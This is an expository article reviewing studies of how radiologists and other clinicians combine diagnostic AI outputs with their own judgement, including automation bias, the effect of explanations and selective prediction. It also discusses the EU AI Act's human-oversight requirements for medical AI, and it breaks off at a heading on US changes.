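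For each finding, radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and middle of the chest.

Participants followed one of three plans. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases once, 15 under each condition. Another 33, all from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases four times, once under each condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. In the two smaller groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's readings of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

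Before they began, participants saw the AI's accuracy figures and 50 example X-rays with its outputs. This resembles the learning phase of a forward simulation experiment, but participants were not then tested on how well they could predict the AI's outputs.

Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital set the ground truth by reading every X-ray with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Many chest findings have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with these experts. The choice of experts affects the AI's measured performance. When the researchers instead used the average reading of the other participants as the ground truth, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. For pneumothorax alone, judged against the Mount Sinai experts, it outperformed 43%.

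### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

Seeing the AI's output brought the radiologists' probabilities closer to the AI's, reducing the average difference from 21 percentage points to 17. But it brought them no closer to the experts' judgments. If a radiologist gives a probability of 30% and the experts say the finding is present, her error is 70 points. Radiologists who saw only the X-ray had an average error of 22.6 points. Adding the AI's output changed this by +0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to +1.1. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, a small but statistically significant improvement.

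The AI's output did contain useful information. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's output would have been more accurate than 86% of the participants.

The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Seeing the AI's output made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was between about 20% and 60%. It also improved their accuracy when they were initially unsure and reduced it when they were already confident that a finding was absent.

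More information should not make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average, because they could ignore any uninformative output. The radiologists must therefore have misjudged what a middling output meant.

### How much an output should change a diagnosis

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here with odds. A radiologist starts with the odds of disease before looking at the X-ray, multiplies them by a factor for her own reading, and multiplies the result by a factor for the AI's output. The AI's factor is:

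P(output | disease, her reading) / P(output | no disease, her reading)

To work this out, she has to know how likely the AI was to give this output for an X-ray that looks this way to her, both if the patient has the disease and if the patient doesn't.

Suppose that one patient in ten has a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist finds the X-ray suspicious in 80% of patients who have the disease and 20% of those who don't, so a suspicious X-ray raises the odds by a factor of 4, making them 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the X-ray. It flags 90% of all patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, which suggests a factor of 9. If she multiplies the odds by 9, they become 36 to 9, a probability of 80%.

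That factor is too high because it comes from all patients, whereas she already knows that this X-ray looks suspicious. Some healthy people have a shadow that looks like disease, which can mislead both her and the AI. The table divides the same imaginary patients by how their X-rays look to her.

| X-rays | AI flags, disease present | AI flags, disease absent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 10% | 9 |
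| Suspicious to the radiologist | 96% | 32% | 3 |
| Clear to the radiologist | 66% | 4.5% | About 15 |

The correct factor for a suspicious X-ray is 3, which gives odds of 12 to 9 and a probability of about 57%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease. The X-rays of 80 of them look suspicious, and the AI flags about 77 of those 80. Of the 900 healthy people, 180 have suspicious X-rays, and the AI flags about 58 of them. So about 77 of the 135 flagged patients have the disease.

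If the AI flagged every X-ray that looked suspicious to her, the factor would be 1, because she could predict the flag from her own reading and would learn nothing new about the patient from it.

An unexpected output should get more weight than the AI's overall record suggests. If the X-ray looks clear to the radiologist and the AI flags it, the probability of disease should rise to 29%, but the factor of 9 from the overall record would raise it to only 20%. A radiologist who neglects the overlap in this example will give too much weight to the AI's agreement and too little to its disagreement.

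A radiologist who expects the AI to agree with her, which is called belief projection, can still mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. She may expect agreement because she thinks that she and the AI are both usually right, rather than because she thinks the same shadows mislead them both.

### Estimating the two mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with this ideal using a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication of odds into addition:

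log [p(ω = 1 | *s*ₐ, *s*ₕ) / p(ω = 0 | *s*ₐ, *s*ₕ)] = *b* · log [π(*s*ₐ | ω = 1, *s̃*) / π(*s*ₐ | ω = 0, *s̃*)] + *d* · log [π(ω = 1 | *s*ₕ) / π(ω = 0 | *s*ₕ)]

Here ω is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The AI's output is *s*ₐ, and *s*ₕ is everything the radiologist knows without it. The radiologist's probability after seeing the AI's output is p, and π is a correct probability. The weights *b* and *d* measure how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI's output and to their own information, respectively.

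The symbol *s̃* stands for what the radiologist takes into account when judging how informative the AI's output is. It equals *s*ₕ if they allow for the overlap and is empty if they treat the AI as independent. In the worked example, the first term on the right would be log 3 if they allow for the overlap and log 9 if they don't, and the last term would be log (4/9). A perfect reasoner allows for the overlap and has *b* = *d* = 1.

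The researchers use "automation neglect" for cases where *b* is smaller than *d* and "automation bias" for cases where *b* is larger. Their use of "automation bias" covers more than accepting a wrong output. They use "signal dependence neglect" for treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading.

To estimate the correct probabilities, the researchers trained a machine-learning program to predict the experts' diagnosis from the AI's output and the radiologist's unaided reading. They then checked which version of the formula best matched the probabilities that the 68 radiologists in the two smaller groups gave after seeing the AI's output. The comparison used 11,420 pairs of readings.

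| What the radiologist allows for | Weight on AI (*b*) | Weight on own reading (*d*) | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The version without overlap fits much better than the others. Its low weight on the AI means that a radiologist treats a factor of 9 from the AI as 9^0.26, or about 1.8. In the worked example, the odds would be (4/9)^0.88 × 9^0.26 = 0.87, a probability of 46%. Neglecting the overlap makes the AI's flag seem too strong, but the low weight more than offsets this, so the radiologist ends up below the correct 57%, though closer to it than the 31% she started with.

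### How a middling output misleads

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a radiologist makes only this mistake and weighs their own reading correctly, the AI's output never makes their decision worse. It moves the radiologist's estimate in the right direction, but not far enough.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, this output raises the odds of the finding by a factor of about 2.4. But the radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow. If the AI usually gives much higher probabilities when such a shadow reflects a real finding, an output of 30% is evidence against the finding.

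If the correct factor is 0.5 and a radiologist's own reading put the probability at 31%, she should lower it to 18%. If she used the estimated weights and ignored the overlap, she would raise it to 38%. The participants made this kind of mistake. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their own probabilities on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

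The researchers also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist neglected the overlap but weighed everything else correctly. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the AI's output changed radiologists' distance from the experts' answer and how much it would have changed a perfect reasoner's.

| Effect of neglecting the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change | Perfect reasoner |
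|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The AI helped radiologists a lot on a quarter of the readings and harmed them a little on the rest, so overall it made almost no difference. The fitted formula predicts the direction of all three changes but makes them much too small (−1.8, +0.1 and +2.3 points), so radiologists were evidently also doing something it does not capture.

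Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore found a worse fit for a model in which radiologists always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. They had tested this model as a simple version of the idea that radiologists revise their estimates only upwards because they fear being blamed for a missed disease.

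### Poor reasoning or wrong expectations

The researchers inferred what radiologists believed about the AI from their diagnoses, without asking them to predict its output. They did not determine whether the radiologists reasoned badly, or reasoned well but from an incorrect mental model of the AI.

A radiologist might know that the AI responds to the same shadows as she does and still fail to discount its agreement. Another might believe that the AI detects things she can't see, and so sensibly treat its output as independent. Both would produce the same numbers in the experiment, but a hospital would need to help the first with combining evidence and give the second better information about the AI.

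Asking the group of 35 to predict the AI's probability before they saw it could have helped to separate poor reasoning from wrong expectations of the AI. Suppose a radiologist predicted 70% for a suspicious X-ray, saw 30% and became more confident that the finding was present. That would suggest poor reasoning. If she had predicted 15%, becoming more confident would make sense, and her mistake would be the prediction.

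The estimated weights also depend on taking radiologists' stated probabilities literally. A radiologist who sets the slider to 5% may just mean "very unlikely", even if the finding is present in 15% of such cases. When the researchers adjusted the unaided readings to match how often findings were present, the weight on the AI rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own reading fell to 0.64. These are nearly equal, so the claim that radiologists undervalue the AI relative to themselves depends largely on the unadjusted numbers. The formula without overlap still fitted best, so the conclusion that radiologists neglect overlap is better supported.

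Even that finding is less certain for some judgements, such as whether an X-ray was abnormal in any way. In their November 2025 revision, Agarwal and colleagues could not tell statistically whether radiologists allowed for the overlap when making this judgement. Using a revised method in August 2026, they found that radiologists neglected it too. The estimates for the two main findings hardly changed between the revisions.

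### Dividing cases between radiologists and AI

Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude, hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. For each possible AI output, they chose the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = *m* × *V* + *C*

Here *m* is the cost in dollars of missing a finding. *V* is the expected harm from wrong decisions, where a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm half as harmful counts as 0.5. *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time, which is about $10 per patient, or zero if the AI decides alone.

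For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs far more, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, they would usually see the output for the cases they handled. Even at $10,000 per missed finding, 21% of cases would go to the AI alone, because a radiologist would make the same decision and reviewing the case would waste time.

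Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists follows from the earlier results. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its output made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they used its output. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and they did better without its output.

If a hospital hid uncertain outputs, radiologists would soon realise that a missing output meant the AI was unsure, and might treat the case as difficult or more likely to be abnormal. The researchers acknowledge that dividing cases could change radiologists' expectations, but they did not test this. They also considered one finding at a time, whereas the AI might be confident about one part of an X-ray and uncertain about another. A newer and more accurate classifier than CheXpert would probably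 change the division too.

The recommendation also assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes, and the researchers call for studies of whether training or experience would help. The tutorial in Ewals and colleagues' study taught radiologists where an AI tends to fail. A lesson on overlap would have to show them which of their own errors the AI shares, for example by using X-rays that misled both.

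### Differences between radiologists and the effect of experience

The average weights hide large differences between radiologists. With the AI's output, 48% of them became more accurate on the two main findings. Martin (2026) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* to find out who benefited. He included 15 findings instead of two, and counted a reading as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. This slight gain is consistent with the original result, especially as most of the 15 findings are rare and easy to rule out.

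Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more from the AI predictions, as did those who were better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, a one-standard-deviation improvement in calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points. This relationship was not statistically significant in the largest group alone, which had 159 radiologists, so it needs confirming. If it holds, using an AI well depends partly on knowing how often one is wrong. Martin did not measure whether better-calibrated radiologists also had more accurate expectations of the AI.

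The experiment could not show what happens after months of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, though some still rejected about half and others accepted nearly all.

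Radiologists in regular practice therefore change how much weight they give an AI, and the low weight in the experiment may partly reflect unfamiliarity with CheXpert. But a falling rejection rate does not show that they had learned to allow for overlap. They may have found that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to check its outputs less carefully. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each radiologist thought before seeing the AI's output. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring but is weak evidence about individual diagnoses.

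## Whether doctors notice when the AI is wrong

A doctor who has stopped checking an AI will accept its mistakes along with its correct outputs. Automation bias means accepting a wrong automated output that one would have rejected or corrected unaided. Researchers test for it by showing doctors outputs that the researchers know are wrong. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), gave six breast radiologists wrong advice on mammograms. The radiologists followed it about a third of the time, or about a sixth when it came with heatmaps.

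### Mammograms with altered advice

Two of the radiologists had little experience, two had a moderate amount and two had a lot. Each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked alone the first time, with an AI's recommendation the second time, and with the recommendation and a saliency map the third time. The AI's recommendations resembled the categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms, where 3 means "probably benign" and 4 means suspicious enough to consider a biopsy. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category.

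AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes two kinds of biased decision. In half of the altered cases, radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, and the researchers counted automation bias if they followed it. In the other half, they decided first, and the researchers counted "anchoring" if they then changed a correct answer towards the wrong recommendation. Without heatmaps, radiologists made 65 biased decisions out of 180 (36.1%) when the AI came first and 61 out of 180 (33.9%) when it came second. With heatmaps, they made 32 (17.8%) and 31 (17.2%).

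When the AI's recommendation came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced followed 30.0% without heatmaps and about one in six with them. Each pair made only 60 of these decisions, so the gap between the pairs was seven decisions without heatmaps and about two with them.

The heatmaps may not have caused the whole improvement. The radiologists saw them last, after they had read all 200 mammograms twice and used the AI on each one. The raw counts imply that heatmaps multiplied the odds of automation bias by 0.38, but the statistically adjusted effect is weaker, at 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which would lower a rate of 36% to about 24%.

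The way the researchers created the errors could also have helped doctors notice them. If the AI rates a mammogram "probably benign" and the researchers raise this to "suspicious" without changing the heatmap, the heatmap still comes from the calculation behind the original rating, so it may look unconvincing beside the new one. When an AI makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation and may support the wrong diagnosis. In another study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, radiographers and students became less accurate when they saw a heatmap, and recovered only when they also saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

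Half of the 200 mammograms showed cancer and the AI's error rate was far higher than a hospital would accept, so these percentages don't estimate how often radiologists follow wrong advice at work. Radiologists also often disagree by one category without any AI, so some of the 65 decisions would probably have been wrong anyway.

### How often doctors follow wrong advice

An earlier mammography experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists made-up suggestions and told them these came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when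 the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These differences overstate the harm from wrong suggestions if right ones also improved accuracy.

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 compared how radiologists read mammograms with wrong AI suggestions and without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI missed something on 14 of the 60 mammograms and marked something harmless on 14. On the mammograms where the AI missed cancers, the typical radiologist found 71% of the cancers alone but only 39% with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked at these mammograms less thoroughly. Radiologists can't notice a cancer the AI missed if the absence of a mark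 leads them not to look there.

Developers could lower the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammography reading, recommends considering radiologists' reactions to missed cancers when setting thresholds. But a lower threshold produces more marks to check. In the eye-tracking study, mammograms with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, versus 25 seconds for those with none.

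Experience protects doctors from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 both times. Each group probably had only three people, so this doesn't show that senior readers are immune. The most experienced radiologists in both mammography experiments were misled fairly often.

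The rate also depends heavily on what researchers count. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of them. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the effect, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12 readings went from correct to incorrect.

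Those twelve readings are 0.2% of all the assisted readings and 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong. But pathologists had the correct diagnosis without the AI in at most 39 of those 120. So when they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer at least 31% of the time, which is similar to the rate in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment. Some of them might have changed their minds without the AI, because they made the two diagnoses at different times. The AI also corrected 477 diagnoses, far more than the twelve that were lost. If an AI's errors are rare, doctors can do better with it than without it even if they are poor at noticing those errors.

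### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

In the 2024 experiment in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, some saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When it was wrong, the rates were only 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians in both groups spent less than a second longer considering wrong advice than right advice, so they seldom seem to have become suspicious. Those who saw boxes agreed with the advice more quickly, even when it was wrong.

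Written explanations can be more misleading than pictures. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI's suggestions on 80 chest X-rays each. The participants could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The AI named one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images without an explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

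When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only a written explanation than with only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet they liked written explanations best. They also thought the version with maps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although the AI was equally accurate in all four versions.

Three radiologists rated how medically accurate each written explanation was. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was fairly accurate, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. For example, an explanation might correctly describe a cloudy area at the base of the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. A doctor who checks the description against the X-ray will find it correct and may accept the diagnosis too.

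A poor explanation can be useful when the AI's diagnosis is wrong, because it gives the doctor a reason to doubt the AI. When good explanations came with correct suggestions and poor explanations with wrong ones, participants who saw both text and a saliency map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. When explanation quality and correctness did not match, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and doctors can't tell in advance whether the two will match.

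Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared laypeople with doctors. They asked 623 laypeople to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs each, two of which the AI got wrong. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
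|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. They seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its errors. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, the language model's explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the explanations helped the public on average, but they could still badly mislead a person with one worrying mole.

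Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming the skin disease in a photograph. Working alone, the physicians put the correct disease first 11.5% of the time, and with the AI's help, that rose by 21.5 percentage points. They gained the most when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and the least when they saw the language model's explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong outputs hardly changed their accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

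The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were nearly always wrong without the AI, so they had few correct diagnoses to lose. Their accuracy stayed the same when they replaced one wrong diagnosis with another that the AI had suggested. This weakens the study's conclusion that physicians can resist the AI's errors. Better evidence that expertise helps comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

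### Deciding before seeing the AI

Doctors who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer might find it easier to reject a wrong one. Xu and colleagues and Pesapane and colleagues both recommend this order, but their results support it only weakly.

Xu and colleagues had half of their participants decide first and then see the AI's answer. The other half saw the answer first, then reconsidered with it hidden. Both halves ended up with the same information and about the same accuracy. The difference was 0.5 points among the public and 2 points among physicians, with a confidence interval for physicians from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. The abstract reports that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but this refers to how many participants counted as "deferential".

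Participants counted as deferential if they were correct only on cases that the AI also got right. Seeing the AI's output first raised the share of deferential participants by 8.4 points among the public, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians who saw the language model's explanations. The measure works poorly for the physicians because each of them saw only two or three wrong outputs. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would usually get all of those cases wrong, and would therefore often count as deferential.

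In the mammography experiment, the order made almost no difference (65 biased decisions when the AI came first and 61 when it came second). The two numbers are not quite comparable, because radiologists who decided first could be counted only if their first answer was correct. Still, radiologists evidently abandoned many correct answers they had already given. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists dropped a correct first assessment for wrong AI advice at a lower rate, 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the consequences worse.

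Another benefit of deciding first is that the hospital can store each doctor's first diagnosis and later count how many correct ones doctors changed after seeing the AI's answer, and how many wrong ones they fixed. If it stores only the final diagnosis, it can't distinguish a doctor who adopted the AI's mistake from one who made the same mistake independently.

### Noticing an error and predicting one

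A doctor can notice an AI's error without any mental model of the AI. Most participants in the pneumothorax experiment apparently did this by comparing the AI's labels with their own diagnoses.

A doctor who always expects the AI to agree with her can notice its errors only when she has predicted its output incorrectly. Suppose that a finding is either present or absent, and that she correctly diagnoses 70% of the cases that the AI gets wrong. In those cases, the AI's label will contradict both her diagnosis and her prediction, which gives her a chance to notice the error. In the other 30%, she will make the same mistake as the AI, so she will predict its output correctly but won't notice the error. If she became better at diagnosis, she would be able to notice more of the AI's errors but would predict fewer of them.

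Even 70% is optimistic, because she has to stick to her own diagnosis after seeing the AI's. The radiologists in the eye-tracking study found 71% of the cancers in question when they worked alone, but that ability was mostly useless if they failed to look.

A doctor who correctly predicts an AI's output may still be unable to tell whether that output is wrong. A radiologist who knows that an AI marks almost every cluster of calcium deposits in the breast will predict the mark correctly, but she still has to work out whether the deposits are harmless.

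None of the experiments on wrong advice in this section tested the same people on both predicting the AI and rejecting its errors. Kayser and colleagues considered testing whether participants could predict the AI, which they call the closest measure of full transparency. They decided that this test was poorly suited to radiology because the outputs are so nuanced, and instead measured how accurately people judged the AI's suggestions. Folke and colleagues did ask eight people to predict a classifier's outputs and then to judge other outputs, but the prediction scores were too close together to show whether the better predictors were also better at rejecting errors.

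When doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer, researchers could measure both abilities by also asking them to predict that answer. The errors would have to be the AI's own. Pesapane and colleagues chose which recommendations to change, so nobody could have predicted those errors from knowledge of the AI. Xu and colleagues and Kayser and colleagues used mistakes that real classifiers made, which would work better.

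Nobody appears to have tested whether doctors who foresee an AI's error are also more likely to reject it. If they are, training doctors to predict an AI would make patients safer.

### Withholding outputs that are likely to be wrong

Another approach, selective prediction, uses a program to screen for likely AI errors so that the doctor doesn't have to. The program scores each output for reliability and hides those that score too low, leaving the doctor to decide those cases alone. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that a doctor who sees no output will decide as if the AI did not exist. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians.

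The clinicians read the records and chest X-rays of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was contributing to it, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, and the AI gave a separate score for each. It made 135 predictions for 45 patients, and about 75% were right. The researchers picked out 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong. The AI was 91% accurate on the rest.

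Each clinician assessed three patients without the AI and then six with it. For the 28 bad predictions, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score and 134 saw the message "the model defers to you". The table shows how clinicians did on those 28 conditions.

| | No AI | Wrong output shown | Output withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the disease was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
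| False diagnoses, when it was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them, and it prevented the rise in false diagnoses. But missed treatments rose from 31% without the AI to 42% with the wrong predictions hidden, about the same rate as when clinicians saw them. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, although this increase was not statistically significant.

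When the AI gave no score for a disease, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making them confirm beforehand that a withheld score was not evidence for or against the disease. The scores that were shown may also have drawn clinicians' attention to the other diseases. If the AI gives a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, a doctor may settle on heart failure and forget that the patient could have both. Clinicians also rated cases with withheld scores as slightly more difficult.

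The three patients without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences from that baseline. The comparison between showing and withholding the wrong outputs is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to those two groups.

A real system would probably do worse. Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to hide by looking at the correct diagnoses, which a hospital doesn't have when a patient arrives. A real system would have to rely on something like the AI's confidence, which can be high even when the AI is wrong. Doctors would still see those high-confidence errors, among outputs they had learned were usually right.

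Agarwal and colleagues propose that radiologists should handle many uncertain cases without seeing the AI's output, but they did not test whether hiding it would change how radiologists read those X-rays. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that it could, and that radiologists might miss more. A hospital could try to avoid this by not telling radiologists which cases the AI had examined.

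## What oversight rules expect of clinicians and what software updates change

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Most AI that helps doctors make a diagnosis will count as high-risk. Under Article 14, the overseer, who in a hospital will usually be a clinician, must be able to detect "unexpected performance". She can find an output unexpected only if she expected a different one, but the article doesn't require anyone to check whether her expectations are accurate. Accurate expectations can also become wrong as soon as the software is updated.

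### Five abilities

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires manufacturers to enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Only some of these involve predicting outputs.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Does she need to predict outputs? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | Not to understand its limits, but often to notice unexpected performance |
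| Stay aware of automation bias | No |
| Interpret outputs correctly | Partly |
| Decide not to use the system, or override an output | Yes, if she decides before seeing the output |
| Interrupt the system, for example with a stop button | No |

A hospital can detect some unexpected performance without predicting individual outputs. Damar and Yaman's classifier labeled 61 of 920 X-rays positive for pneumothorax. If it labeled 100 of the next 920 positive, the count would show that either the classifier or the patients had changed. But if it missed five more pneumothoraces and flagged five more healthy lungs, the count would still be 61. To detect that change, someone would have to compare the labels with CT scans or notice individual labels they didn't expect. Relying on unexpected labels would not reveal mistakes that the classifier shares with a radiologist who expects its labels to match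 her own readings.

Interpreting an output also involves a kind of prediction. In Agarwal and colleagues' formula, how much an output should change a diagnosis depends on how likely the AI was to give that output for an X-ray that looks this way. A radiologist who decides not to use a classifier on patients with chest drains is also predicting that its labels for them will be unreliable, whereas overriding a label she has already seen requires only her own diagnosis.

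Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment may well have known about it when they followed about a third of the wrong recommendations.

Article 26 of the Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no test of competence. A hospital could offer a tutorial like the one in Ewals and colleagues' study without finding out whether its radiologists can predict an error.

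### When the duties apply to medical devices

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards manufacturers need for compliance were late.

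The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Manufacturers and hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development.

Classifiers already on the market in August 2028 will be exempt until their design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, its manufacturer and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Many European hospitals are public, and this deadline will apply to systems intended for them if they count as public authorities. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would help patients.

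The Commission can also limit how far Article 14 applies to a product whose own safety rules protect people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Medical devices could still be exempted almost entirely from Article 14. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B of Annex I of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 14 is not among the few articles that apply to products in that section. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that high-risk requirements would then apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopted a further act imposing them.

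The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that such devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. It also argued that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. The industry association MedTech Europe saw an advantage in a single set of rules, since manufacturers would not have to comply with both the Act and device law.

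The Council and the European Parliament rejected the move in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But the proposal is also part of a separate reform of device law, which MedTech Europe now calls critical to addressing its concerns. When Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. Its members have a commercial interest in independent testing. Parliament aims to vote on the reform in early 2027, the Council of the EU reports. A manufacturer designing a classifier today therefore can't be sure that Article 14 will ever apply to it.

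### Planned changes in the United States

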